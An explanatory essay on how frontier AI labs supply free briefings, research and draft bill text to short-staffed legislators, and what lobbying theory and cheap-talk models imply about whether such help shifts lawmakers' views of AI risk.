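# Information subsidies from frontier AI labs and lawmakers' views of AI risk

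## What an information subsidy is and why legislators need one

Legislators write rules for companies that know their own business better than any legislator does. Companies often help by supplying briefings, data, testimony and draft bill text. This help is called an information subsidy, which is information that an interested party prepares and gives away so that the recipient saves the cost of producing it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies best placed to provide it are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

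Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) that congressional aides often come to him with no direction except that their boss "wants to do something on AI". That same year, two House members released a draft law on frontier models that ran to nearly 270 pages. An aide in this position has to find out what a frontier model is, which of the alleged risks are real, what kind of rule would reduce them, and how to write that rule in statutory language. She can spend weeks on this, or she can meet with a company that has already done it.

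The term comes from Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, whose book *Beyond Agenda Setting: Information Subsidies and Public Policy* (1982) dealt with the sources who supply information to journalists and officials. Reporters and officials need time to gather information. If a source does the research and hands over a finished report, they need almost none, and people use more of the information that is easy to get. The source takes on the work and in return decides what goes into the report. Scholars later applied the idea mainly to the media, as Gandy observed in *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, but it can also be used to assess who has power in policymaking.

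Recipients can reject information subsidies. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* tracked the news releases and other handouts sent to an Indianapolis television station over four weeks in 1987. Producers and editors kept fewer than a quarter in their first selection, choosing material from non-profits and interest groups most often and material from government and business least often. A television station can be selective because it has its own reporters, but a congressional office that has to deal with AI may have nobody to research the subject.

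Labs can offer some private information, meaning facts about a model or a company that outsiders cannot check without the company's consent. A lab knows how its unreleased models perform on tests for dangerous abilities, what went into the training data, how customers misuse the product, and roughly what the next model will be able to do. Universities have trouble reproducing this knowledge. Asu Ozdaglar, who heads electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, told the Associated Press in 2024 that academia's big challenge was access to computing resources, which industry has (*The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, ABC News).

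The rest of what they offer is background research that a competent aide could put together in a week or two, such as an explanation of how a language model works or a summary of European law. As a remedy, hiring more and better staff would replace this research but would do much less to supply the private information.

### Who does the technical work in Congress

A House member has a personal staff of about 15. An average of 8.4 work in Washington and the rest work in the district, according to Petersen (2023) in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*. The Washington group includes the chief of staff, the scheduler and the press aides, so policy falls to a legislative director and a few legislative assistants, who each cover several subjects. Senators have about 42 staff each, based on totals in Petersen and Wolanin (2023), *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*.

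Specialists are more likely to work on committee staffs, because a committee handles the same subjects year after year. House committees had 1,170 staff in 2023 and Senate committees 1,194 in 2022. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology legislation along with health care, energy and telecommunications, had 88.

Congress's support agencies assist both. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs. By its own count, GAO's science and technology team gave Congress over 90 technical consultations in 2024, to serve 535 members across all fields of science. Congress looks elsewhere for the rest of the advice it needs. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, lists lobbyists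 and industry associations among the usual outside sources, along with universities, think tanks and the National Academies.

Congressional staff earn decent pay by ordinary standards, but Transformer points out that AI companies can offer salaries and stock that Congress cannot match. A House legislative assistant earned a median of $80,110 in 2025 and a legislative director $122,657, both in 2026 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). The sample includes only people who held the same job for the full calendar year, so it misses anyone who quit partway. Assistants' pay has risen by nearly 18% after inflation since 2016. On Senate committees, the median "professional staff member", a common title for a subject specialist, made $111,404 in fiscal 2024, according to another Congressional Research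 Service count. No House aide may earn more than $228,000, however rare their skills.

Staff turnover is also high. In 2022 the House raised personal-office budgets by 21% and set a pay floor of $45,000 to reduce it. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, found that retention improved by 8% that year, but turnover was still the second worst since at least 2001. LegiStorm also found that Republican House offices had nearly 75% more turnover than Democratic ones in 2025, when Republicans held the majority. Hammond thinks the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right, so the offices with the most influence over what passed that year may have been among the least equipped to judge it.

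Omar Awan, who spent 22 years in the House's administrative office and led its salary analysis, says in *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026) that when staff leave, offices lose expertise, spend time training newcomers and have less capacity to legislate. Offices have filled the gaps with temporary labor. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Awan puts policy staff at about 21% of the workforce in House members' offices and interns and other temporary staff at 19%. Permanent entry-level jobs fell by about 16% between 2016 and 2025, and only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed on or come back. An aide who learns something about AI and then leaves takes that knowledge with her, and the AI companies will brief her successor.

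It is harder to say how many aides have technical training, because House payroll records, the basis for most of these figures, don't include education. Surveys give a rough idea of how staff rate themselves. In *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024), 84% of senior staff called adequate staff knowledge and skills "very important" to a working Congress, while 54% were satisfied with the present level. 81% felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job. Only 138 of the more than 2,700 people invited responded, and overwhelmed staff may have been more likely to respond than contented staff, or less likely because they were too busy. *State of the Congress 2024* also reports that the share of staff "very satisfied" with their access to nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch rose by 20 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

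### Where the policy staff went

Congress used to have more of this expertise. Noveck (2025) testified to a House committee that committee staff were roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that the expertise at the three support agencies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. The 40% figure fits the House much better than the Senate. Petersen's counts, which are rough because they come from telephone directories, show House committee staff falling 41%, from 1,991 in 1980 to 1,170 in 2023. Senate committees lost about 9% over nearly the same period. Most of the House's loss, which it has never reversed, came in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut committee staff by a third, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258, and closed Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

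Staffing changes in members' own offices are less well known but more revealing about the need for subsidies. Each House member can spend a fixed budget almost freely, so hiring shows what the member values. In *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021) sorted 236,000 quarterly payroll records from 1,090 offices by each person's main duties. The median office's spending on policy staff fell from 27.1% of its budget in the 1995–96 Congress to 18.3% in the 2013–14 Congress. The money moved to constituent service and, above all, public relations.

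Spending on policy staff changed less steadily in dollars than in percentage terms. The median rose to $316,245 in 2009–10 because office budgets were growing, then fell by nearly $90,000 when the House cut them. Offices chose to let policy aides go and keep the staff who dealt with voters and the press.

Crosson and colleagues tested two explanations for the decline in policy aides. The first was that Republicans, who wanted smaller government, began by cutting their own staff. If so, Democratic offices should have kept their policy aides, or at least hired new ones after winning the majority in 2006, but they did neither. The decline was about equal in both parties, continued under majorities of either party, and appeared within the offices of the same members over time. Crosson and colleagues favor the second explanation, that party leaders now write most major legislation while control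 of the chamber depends on a few seats, so an ordinary member gains little from a policy expert and a good deal from a press secretary. One aide they interviewed had worked for a Democrat in a safe New England seat. When that office lost one person in Washington and one in the district, it could afford to replace only one, and it hired in the district.

If this is right, money alone will not fix the shortage, because an office with a bigger budget might well hire another press aide and would still welcome a free policy memo from a lab. Constituents also place heavy demands on offices. According to Noveck's testimony, Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and requests a year.

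### State legislatures and the model-bill study

State legislatures have even less staff, and they have been busier with AI. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, by Transformer's count, or about 28 per state. Many of them legislate part-time. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon state representative, said in 2012 that his staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature was out of session.

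Whisnant was explaining why he valued the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft model bills together. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014), which quotes him, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether thinly staffed legislators rely on text written by business. ALEC suits such a test because it makes no campaign donations. It gives legislators bill text, talking points, research and expert witnesses, often within hours of a request.

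Hertel-Fernandez combined a leaked internal scorecard, which listed 231 state laws from 1995 based on ALEC model bills, with a survey of state legislators from the same year. Across 49 states, his statistical model predicts 14 ALEC laws where legislators spent the least time on policy work and about two where they spent the most. A one-standard-deviation decrease in that time is associated with nearly three more laws, which is a lot given that the median state passed three.

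He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those who chaired no committee, and so had few staff, are predicted to take 17% of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more leadership posts. Among the most conservative legislators, who already agreed with ALEC, the gap was much wider, at 35% compared with 10%. Among the most liberal, resources made no measurable difference. Free bill text seems to have influenced legislators who already wanted that sort of bill but lacked the time to write it.

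Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges most of the design's limits. The data cover one year and include no outside change to a legislature's capacity, so they cannot show what the same legislators would have done with more staff. Committee chairs differ from backbenchers in staff, but they have also served longer and may have agendas of their own. A later paper by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, at least shows that the volume of copying in 1995 was not a fluke. It compared nearly 1,000 leaked model proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013 and estimated that 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones derived from them. But state legislators also copy from one another, and *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* argues that such totals cannot show that special interests dominate until someone compares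 their influence with that of other sources.

The ALEC case also differs from AI because conservative legislators in 1995 had settled views on taxes and unions, while many legislators in 2026 have no settled view on AI risk. The study offers little evidence of how free help affects legislators who haven't made up their minds.

### Informing, persuading and paying

An information subsidy reduces the time and effort a legislator's office must spend on a piece of work. People often confuse it with two other kinds of lobbying influence, paying and persuading. Paying means giving a legislator something she values for its own sake, such as a campaign donation, in the hope of a favor. Persuading means changing her mind about a bill. An information subsidy doesn't have to do either. Suppose a senator already worries that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and she receives free draft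 text on the screening of DNA orders. Her funds and opinions stay the same, but she now has a bill that her staff would not have had time to write.

In practice, one visit can do more than one of these things. ALEC gave no donations, but its corporate members paid for legislators' trips, and its meetings included baseball games and subsidized childcare. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, AI lobbyists describe their work primarily as education. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, said that briefings build trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". That trust presumably helps when a vote does come up. The same article reports that most AI lobbyists mainly wanted to convince Washington that fears about the technology were overblown, which is persuasion even when it is presented as a slide deck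 on how the models work.

A lab's free help could affect legislators in two ways, and either could happen without the other. It might change what they believe about AI risk, including which dangers are real, how serious they are, and how soon they will arrive. It might also change what they work on, because the bills that come with free research and draft text are the ones their few aides can get done.

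## The theory of lobbying as a subsidy

Until the mid-2000s, the leading theories treated lobbying as a way to pay legislators or persuade them. Neither kind of theory easily explained why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed that lobbyists mainly help these legislators do what they already want to do.

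### Exchange, persuasion and the friendly legislator

Exchange theories treat lobbying as a trade of campaign money for votes. The trade is hard to enforce because a legislator can take the money and vote as she likes, and the donor cannot sue. Some theorists answered that the two sides deal with each other for years and have reputations to protect. Others thought donors pay part before the vote and the rest afterwards.

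The price of a vote also looks too low. Hall and Deardorff describe Thomas Stratmann's study of farm groups' donations, which put the price at an extra $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 in 1990. They point out that ordinary people could occasionally afford a vote at those prices.

Interest groups spend far more on lobbying than on donations to candidates. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, put federal lobbying at $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year over the preceding decade. Political action committees (PACs), through which companies and other groups donate, gave candidates $200 million to $250 million a year. These figures exclude super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Super PACs spent just over $800 million in the 2018 election cycle. Legislators also grant access to groups such as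 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, although few such groups have a PAC.

In persuasion theories, a group knows something that the legislator doesn't, such as how her voters feel or what a bill would do, and tells her in order to change her position. But the group has a reason to distort the information, so she has to decide how much to believe.

Both theories imply that lobbyists should concentrate on legislators who might change their minds. But in a 1963 study of trade policy, Bauer, Pool and Dexter found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on committed supporters, and later, more systematic research confirmed this. PACs also give most of their money to legislators who already agree with them.

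Austen-Smith and Wright defended the persuasion theory by suggesting that lobbyists visit allies to undo the other side's lobbying. In their model, though, lobbyists visit only allies who are wavering, and they visit undecided legislators more often. Hall and Deardorff thought these predictions didn't fit the evidence. They also asked why lobbyists give legislators long policy analyses. A legislator deciding how to vote can rely on party leaders, colleagues, committee reports and polls. A long analysis is more useful to someone who has to write the bill.

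### Five assumptions and a budget

In Hall and Deardorff's theory, a lobbyist adds to a legislator's resources rather than changing her preferences. They call this help a legislative subsidy. It consists of free policy information, political intelligence and labor for allies, who are legislators that already want progress on the lobbyist's issue. Political intelligence includes head counts, procedural advice and warnings about what opponents will do. One senator said in 1960 that lobbyists could tell him "in thirty minutes or less what it would take me hours to learn".

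The theory rests on five assumptions. A legislator has to work to influence policy, by writing bills, negotiating and lining up votes. Her office has limited time, information and staff. She cares about several issues, and about some more than others. Lobbyists specialize in a few issues, so they know more about those issues and have more time for them than she does.

Her problem is then like a household's with a fixed income. Suppose her staff has 100 hours to spend, and each hour produces one unit of progress on any issue. If Pa is her progress on AI and Po is her progress on all other issues, her budget line is Pa + Po = 100, which contains every combination that uses all the hours. An indifference curve joins combinations she values equally, and it shows how much progress on other issues she would give up for a little more on AI. She does best where the budget line just touches the highest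 indifference curve she can reach.

A simple formula for her preferences is:

U = a ln(Pa) + (1 − a) ln(Po)

Here U is her satisfaction, ln is the natural logarithm, and a is the weight she puts on AI, between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithm, each further hour on an issue adds less to her satisfaction than the one before. One more hour on AI adds about a/Pa, and one more on other issues adds about (1 − a)/Po. Her satisfaction is highest when these are equal, which happens when she spends the fraction a of her hours on AI. A weak ally with a = 0.1 spends 10 hours on AI and 90 on other issues, while a strong ally with a = 0.5 spends 50 on each.

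### Simple and matching grants

Suppose a lab lends the weak ally 20 hours of skilled labor to use as she likes, which is called a simple grant. She now has 120 hours and still wants to spend a tenth of them on AI, so AI gets 12 hours and other issues get 108. The lab's 20 hours have added two hours of work on AI.

Much the same can happen when the help is useful only for AI. Hall and Deardorff give the example of a lobbyist who supplies material for a speech that the legislator had already decided to give. Her staff would have written it anyway, and they spend the time saved on something else. But she can move only the hours she was already going to spend on AI. If the lab's 20 hours can be used only for AI, the weak ally drops her own 10 hours of AI work and ends up with 20 hours on AI and 100 on other issues, which means half of the lab's help has still gone elsewhere.

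Lobbyists can limit this leakage by tying their help to the legislator's own effort. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think it is more realistic, because a lobbyist can't introduce a bill or bargain with a committee chair, so someone in the legislator's office has to do part of the work. In their example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the legislator likes it, and she tells her aide to drop what he is doing and work on it with the lobbyist.

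If the lab supplies two hours for every hour that the lawmaker's staff spends on AI, h staff hours become 3h hours of work. The AI part of her satisfaction is then a ln(3h), which equals a ln(3) + a ln(h). The first term is constant, so her best choice of h does not change. The weak ally's staff still spends 10 hours on AI and the lab adds 20, which makes 30 hours of work on AI and 90 on other issues. The same 20 hours from the lab now add 20 hours of work on its issue instead of two. Under the same match, the strong ally goes from 50 hours on each to 150 on AI and 50 on other issues, with the lab supplying the extra 100.

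### Crowding out

The other issues lose nothing in that example because the logarithmic formula for the legislator's preferences fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. This elasticity measures how readily someone switches between two goods when one becomes cheaper. Hall and Deardorff use a more general formula that allows any positive elasticity.

The weak ally again starts with 10 hours on AI and 90 on other issues, with an elasticity of 2. The match triples the progress on AI she gets from each hour of staff time. At this elasticity, the ratio of her AI hours to her other hours also triples, from 1:9 to 3:9. She now spends 25 of her own hours on AI and 75 on other issues, and the lab adds 50, bringing the work on AI to 75 hours. Other issues lose 15 hours because the subsidized work draws staff time away from them, an effect called crowding out.

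With an elasticity of one half, she would use the match to save time, cutting her own AI work to about six hours. The totals would be about 18 hours on AI and 94 on other issues. Hall and Deardorff suspect that only lobbyists who work closely with a legislator could guess which kind of legislator she is.

| Legislator and type of help | Lab's hours | Total hours on AI | Total hours on other issues |
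|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ally, no help | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Weak ally, simple grant usable on any issue | 20 | 12 | 108 |
| Weak ally, hours usable only on AI | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Weak ally, two-for-one match | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Weak ally, same match, elasticity of 2 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Strong ally, no help | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong ally, two-for-one match | 100 | 150 | 50 |

Hall and Deardorff's main ethical worry comes from crowding out. A legislator who takes free help on a cause she believes in has done nothing corrupt, and she is likely to feel grateful. But some of her constituents may lose because her staff never reaches an item far down its list, and neither she nor her aide is likely to know which item that was. Groups that can pay for lobbyists, most of them business groups, get more of her time than groups that cannot.

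The same thing could happen within AI policy. If "other issues" includes AI risks on which nobody offers help, a subsidy for work on one danger could reduce work on another, even if nobody argues that the neglected danger is unimportant.

### Whom lobbyists should help

Hall and Deardorff first use the model to predict whom lobbyists will approach. They expect lobbyists to help allies, and the strongest allies most, because those legislators put more of any extra time into the shared cause. Lobbyists would leave opponents alone, because they have no practical way to take resources away from an opponent's office. They would also seldom help uncommitted legislators, whose positions on the issue are weak or unknown, because those legislators might waste the help.

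The next hypotheses are that allies will work harder on the issue once they have the help, that the strongest allies will increase their effort most, and that uncommitted legislators and opponents will do no more than before. The effect should therefore appear in bills, amendments and questions at hearings, and a researcher who looks only for changed votes could miss it.

Campaign money plays little part in this theory. Public interest groups with no donations to offer should still get access to legislators who share their aims, and their help should make those legislators more active. They may have an advantage in research, because journalists tend to treat their reports more favorably than those of companies. Under the theory, an AI safety group could therefore have influence in the same way as a lab. The theory also implies that the two will rarely compete for the same legislator. A safety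 group's draft bill may give one office something to work on without canceling the help a lab gave another.

In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists should also favor productive offices. A committee chair has more expert staff and some control over the agenda, so an hour of help advances her bill further than it would a backbencher's. The offices lobbyists prefer to help may therefore not be the ones that need it most. Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators relied more on model bills when they had fewer leadership posts, but that finding concerns demand for help, while Hall and Deardorff's theory concerns where lobbyists would choose to supply it.

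The hypothesis that labs prefer strong allies is less secure than the others. Hall and Deardorff derive it from the simple grant, where 20 free hours yield two more hours on AI from the weak ally and 10 from the strong one. Under the two-for-one match, both allies give the same return on each hour of the lab's time. The weak ally turns 20 hours into 20 extra hours on AI, and the strong ally turns 100 into 100. With an elasticity of 2, the weak ally does slightly better, giving 65 extra hours for the lab's 50, while the strong ally gives 175 for 150. The strong ally can absorb more help under a match, so a lab with a large policy team would still direct most of its hours to her, but a lab with a small team would have less reason to favor her.

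Hall and Deardorff still expected lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. They thought these conditions seldom occur together, because much of the work on a bill takes place in committees and private negotiations. Even when they do, lobbyists may work through allies by telling them which colleagues are wavering and why.

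Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, tested the theory using a dispute over air pollution rules. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed tighter limits on smog and soot. Health and environmental groups supported the limits, while industries such as steel, mining and utilities faced large costs. Hall and Miler interviewed the main lobbyists in person, used the groups' own records, and looked at which members of Congress then challenged or defended the agency. Lobbyists had chosen friendly legislators, who intervened more when lobbyists gave them more help. This was true for both public interest groups and industry groups, but industry groups had an advantage that their campaign donations did not explain.

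These results favor the subsidy theory over the theory that legislators trade effort for donations. However, they come from a single dispute in which both sides' positions were well known. Lobbyists may also have given the most help to legislators who were already about to act, which is hard to rule out without random assignment.

### When legislators invite the subsidy

In Hall and Deardorff's model, the legislator knows what she wants and accepts the help. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2018) models a policymaker who plans ahead but is unsure whether a reform or the status quo is the right choice. She wants to choose correctly, but studying the question and enacting the reform both take resources. A lobby wants the reform in any case.

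The lobby first decides whether to pay for research, which the policymaker sees. She then decides whether to do her own research. The lobby sees the result and chooses whether to help pay for the reform, and then the policymaker decides on the reform. If her own research favors the reform but has left her unable to afford it, the lobby will cover the shortfall as long as the reform is worth that much to it. She knows this when she commissions her own research.

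Suppose a lawmaker's office has 100 staff hours, a study takes 60, and passing a reform takes 80. The study gets the answer right 90% of the time, and choosing the right policy is worth 200 hours to her. If she had enough hours for both, Ellis and Groll's formulas imply that she would commission the study only when she thought the reform was between about 65% and 73% likely to be right. Below that range she would keep the status quo, and above it she would pass the reform without a study. With only 100 hours she can't do both alone, but a lobby will supply the missing 40 if the study favors the reform. She now commissions the study whenever she thinks the reform is between 50% and about 84% likely to be right. Having fewer hours leads her to commission the study in more cases, because a lobby will supply some of the hours needed to act on it.

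*Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), the published version, describes such subsidies in its abstract as "strategically induced by policymakers". This behavior also changes who gets help. Lobbyists may start with a skeptic, persuade her to look into the matter, and pay for the reform once she is convinced. She looks like an old ally to anyone who sees only the final stage, but someone who sees both her change of position and the money might suspect a bribe.

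If a policymaker already favors a lobby's position, more research can only hurt the lobby, so it may prefer that she can't afford any. In one version, the lobby spends its money on an uninformative study. It then has nothing left to help her with later, and she has no reason to investigate further. A large AI company could hardly convince anyone that it had run out of money, so this tactic probably matters less for frontier labs. But they have as much incentive as any other lobby to leave a friendly legislator's beliefs unexamined.

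In practice, lobbyists often supply both research and labor. Ellis and Groll cite Merck's campaign for its vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which the company provided research, lobbied policymakers, drafted legislation and ran advertisements. Within a year, bills in 24 states proposed requiring the vaccine for teenage girls, and policymakers admitted relying mostly on Merck. Citigroup's lobbyists wrote 70 of the 85 lines of one bill in the House Financial Services Committee. Genentech's lobbyists gave talking points to 42 House members, who entered them in the Congressional Record with few or no changes. The members were divided equally between the parties, which suggests that an ally on one issue need not belong to a particular party.

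### How well the theory fits AI

Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can tell what a group wants. They argue that this is rarely hard, because groups testify and publish their positions, and a lobbyist who lies may lose access for good. The assumption holds to some extent for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, cites a March 2025 letter from OpenAI to the White House science office that set out the company's regulatory proposals and called the Chinese lab DeepSeek "state-controlled". Any congressional aide can read the letter and learn what OpenAI asked for.

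It is harder to know whether a lab and a legislator agree on the details. Both may want to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. The legislator might want outsiders to test each model before release, while the lab might prefer to run the tests itself and publish a summary. If the lab writes the first draft, she may get a bill that serves her goal in the way the lab prefers. Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that such disagreements can bring back the problem of misleading advice, and leave it for future work.

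They also assume that a legislator's main problem is "less incomplete information than the capacity to use information". This assumption fits the background research that labs offer, but not the labs' private information, which staff could not uncover however much time they had.

Regulators have a similar problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the gap in knowledge makes it hard for them not to defer to the companies they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that industry knowledge tends to be scattered across many firms, so collecting it is slow, if possible at all. Staff in a House office with two or three policy aides are probably more tempted to defer, because the office cannot hire specialists in one industry as a regulator can.

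Many legislators also have no settled view on AI risk. Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that labs would give them little help, while persuasion theories imply that labs would mainly target them. In Ellis and Groll's model, a lab can inform legislators first and subsidize them later. Theory alone can't show whether such briefings change minds. A later section covers the field experiments that have tried to find out.

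### When a legislator should believe a lab

The persuasion theories become useful again when labs hold private information, because they specify when a listener should believe a speaker who has a stake in the listener's decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the basic model. It covers what economists call cheap talk, which is statements that a speaker can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check.

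Suppose an AI model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the lab knows the number. A legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the lab wants them slightly looser, by an amount b. If she believed whatever number the lab gave, it would understate the danger by b. She would expect this and correct for it, and the lab would then understate the danger further. She therefore can't trust a precise number, and the lab can credibly communicate only a broad range in which the danger falls.

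*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates that, in this case, full information gets through only if b is zero, though some can get through if b is small. The number of ranges the lab can credibly distinguish falls as b grows. Under the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the lab can distinguish at most two ranges once b reaches 1/12 of the scale, and it can convey nothing once b reaches 1/4.

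With b = 1/20, there are three ranges, with boundaries at roughly 0.53 and 0.87 on the scale from 0 to 1. The legislator learns little from a report of low danger, because it covers more than half the scale. A report of extreme danger is fairly precise, because a lab that wants looser rules has no reason to exaggerate. The pattern reverses for a lab that wants stricter rules, for instance because they would burden its rivals more. Legislators therefore need some idea of whether a lab wants looser or stricter rules before they can interpret its warnings or reassurances.

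Hearing from many labs does not necessarily help a policymaker. *Group Talk* (Libgober and Li, 2024) studies many firms that each have some evidence about a policy and report separately to a policymaker who is harder to convince than they are. Suppose she wants to be 80% sure before she acts, and each firm's evidence is right 70% of the time. If every firm needs less than about 42% confidence to favor the policy, the paper's formula implies that no number of firms can persuade her, because she expects them all to recommend it whatever their evidence shows.

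Libgober and Li show that an association can do better if it has a suitable voting rule and enough members. When the association endorses a policy, the lawmaker learns that enough members voted for it. Their example is the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members voted 715 to 9 in 1913 for a permanent tariff commission and helped win over a skeptical Democratic government. An association of frontier labs with only a handful of members may be too small for this to work.

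The other way to earn belief is to make lying harmful to the speaker or impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. If the legislator knows a lab has run a test and an outsider could check the result, she can take the lab's silence as a sign that the result was bad, so the lab has a reason to disclose it. If she doesn't know the test exists, she can't draw that conclusion, and the lab loses this reason to disclose.

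Reputation can partly substitute for checking. *Who Lobbies Whom?* presents a model in which policymakers promise future access to groups that tell the truth. The promise works best on issues that often attract political attention, because the groups that lobby on them will need access again. AI is now such an issue, so labs that mislead legislators risk losing access. But a legislator can punish a false statement only if she finds out it was false, and she may never find out whether a lab's claims about its internal tests of an AI model were true.

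### Three questions for a counterweight

A counterweight is a source of technical help for legislators that depends less, or not at all, on the labs' goodwill. It might be an office inside the legislature, a civil society group or an independent tester. The theories suggest three questions to ask about each.

Whether a research body can compete with an AI lab for influence over legislators depends partly on whether it supplies labor as well as reports. If a legislator is short of staff time, another 100-page report gives her office more to read. Hall and Deardorff use the term "info-drops" for material that a lobbyist leaves behind, and they regard effective lobbying as working with the office. A lab that helps an aide write an amendment has an advantage over a research body that publishes a better analysis but offers no further help. To compete, the research body would need people who can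 answer the aide's questions, draft text and keep working on the bill as it changes.

An outside expert's usefulness to legislators also depends on whether she can see private information. If she works only from public documents, she can correct a poor explanation of how models work, but she can't tell a legislator whether a lab's account of its unpublished tests is true. If she has access to the model or the records, and can report what she finds without the lab's permission, the lab's claims become closer to verifiable disclosure. Access is less useful if the lab can withdraw it, because she then has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

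The funder of the work may also influence what it covers and how far its conclusions depart from the legislator's interests, which is the b of the cheap-talk model. Libgober and Li point out that outside experts can lose credibility quickly when an audience learns that a lobbyist paid for their opinion. A donor who wants strict AI rules raises the same problem as a company that wants loose ones, though the expected bias is in the opposite direction.

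Whoever pays for the help also decides what it can be used for. A foundation that pays only for work on AI offers something like a matching grant and, like a lab, can crowd out other issues. A legislature that pays for more general staff makes a simple grant. Hall and Miler recall the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's argument that if Congress hired more staff to oversee federal agencies, members would divert some of the staff's time to other priorities. The weak ally with 20 extra hours similarly spent 18 of them on something other than AI.

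## How frontier labs supply information to legislators

Frontier labs brief legislators in private, demonstrate their models, send executives to Washington, write policy papers and suggest wording for bills. Their trade groups pay for aides' travel, and AI companies fund some of the researchers whom legislators consult. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of these channels. It examines how companies might achieve regulatory capture, which it defines as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence.

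Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most worked in universities, research organizations, think tanks and advocacy groups, while one was a congressional aide and another a former aide. Wei showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, which fits the theory that lobbyists influence legislators more by helping them than by paying them.

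These counts show how many interviews raised a channel but can't show whether any channel changed a law. The table may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and left out ways in which industry influence might benefit the public. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, and the paper warns against concluding that they had. By contrast, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law, but this count can't show whether the companies changed a law either.

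### Briefings, demonstrations and executives' visits

In a private briefing, a legislator or her aide gets slides, a short paper and someone to answer questions, which can save days of reading. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the Associated Press in 2024 that educating Congress was "the primary thing that we do". Demand has since grown. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, Albright says that people in Congress want ideas on how AI relates to financial services, or on how to make farming software reliable. Many of the offices asking for help therefore don't specialize in technology.

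Joseph Hoefer, who leads AI work at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that AI had "effectively frozen actual progress on other tech issues" because Congress has limited capacity. This resembles the crowding out Hall and Deardorff describe. But voters and the press were also asking about AI, so legislators might have neglected the other issues even without lobbying.

Executives can tell lawmakers things about upcoming models that aides could not find in published sources. On July 21, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, said that chief executive Sam Altman would brief the Trump administration and lawmakers the following week on the company's next models. The meetings would partly cover what the models could do and how they would affect work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a republished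 Bloomberg story. Federal officials were then finishing a framework for safety reviews of new models. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request before releasing them. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, also planned to meet policymakers in Washington that July to promote his proposal for vetting models.

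Advance word of an unreleased model gives a lawmaker private information that lets her prepare for the product, but she cannot check the description or know what Altman left out. The story does not name any of the lawmakers he planned to meet. The public knew of the plan because Lehane announced it to reporters, and OpenAI could decide how much of the meetings' content to share.

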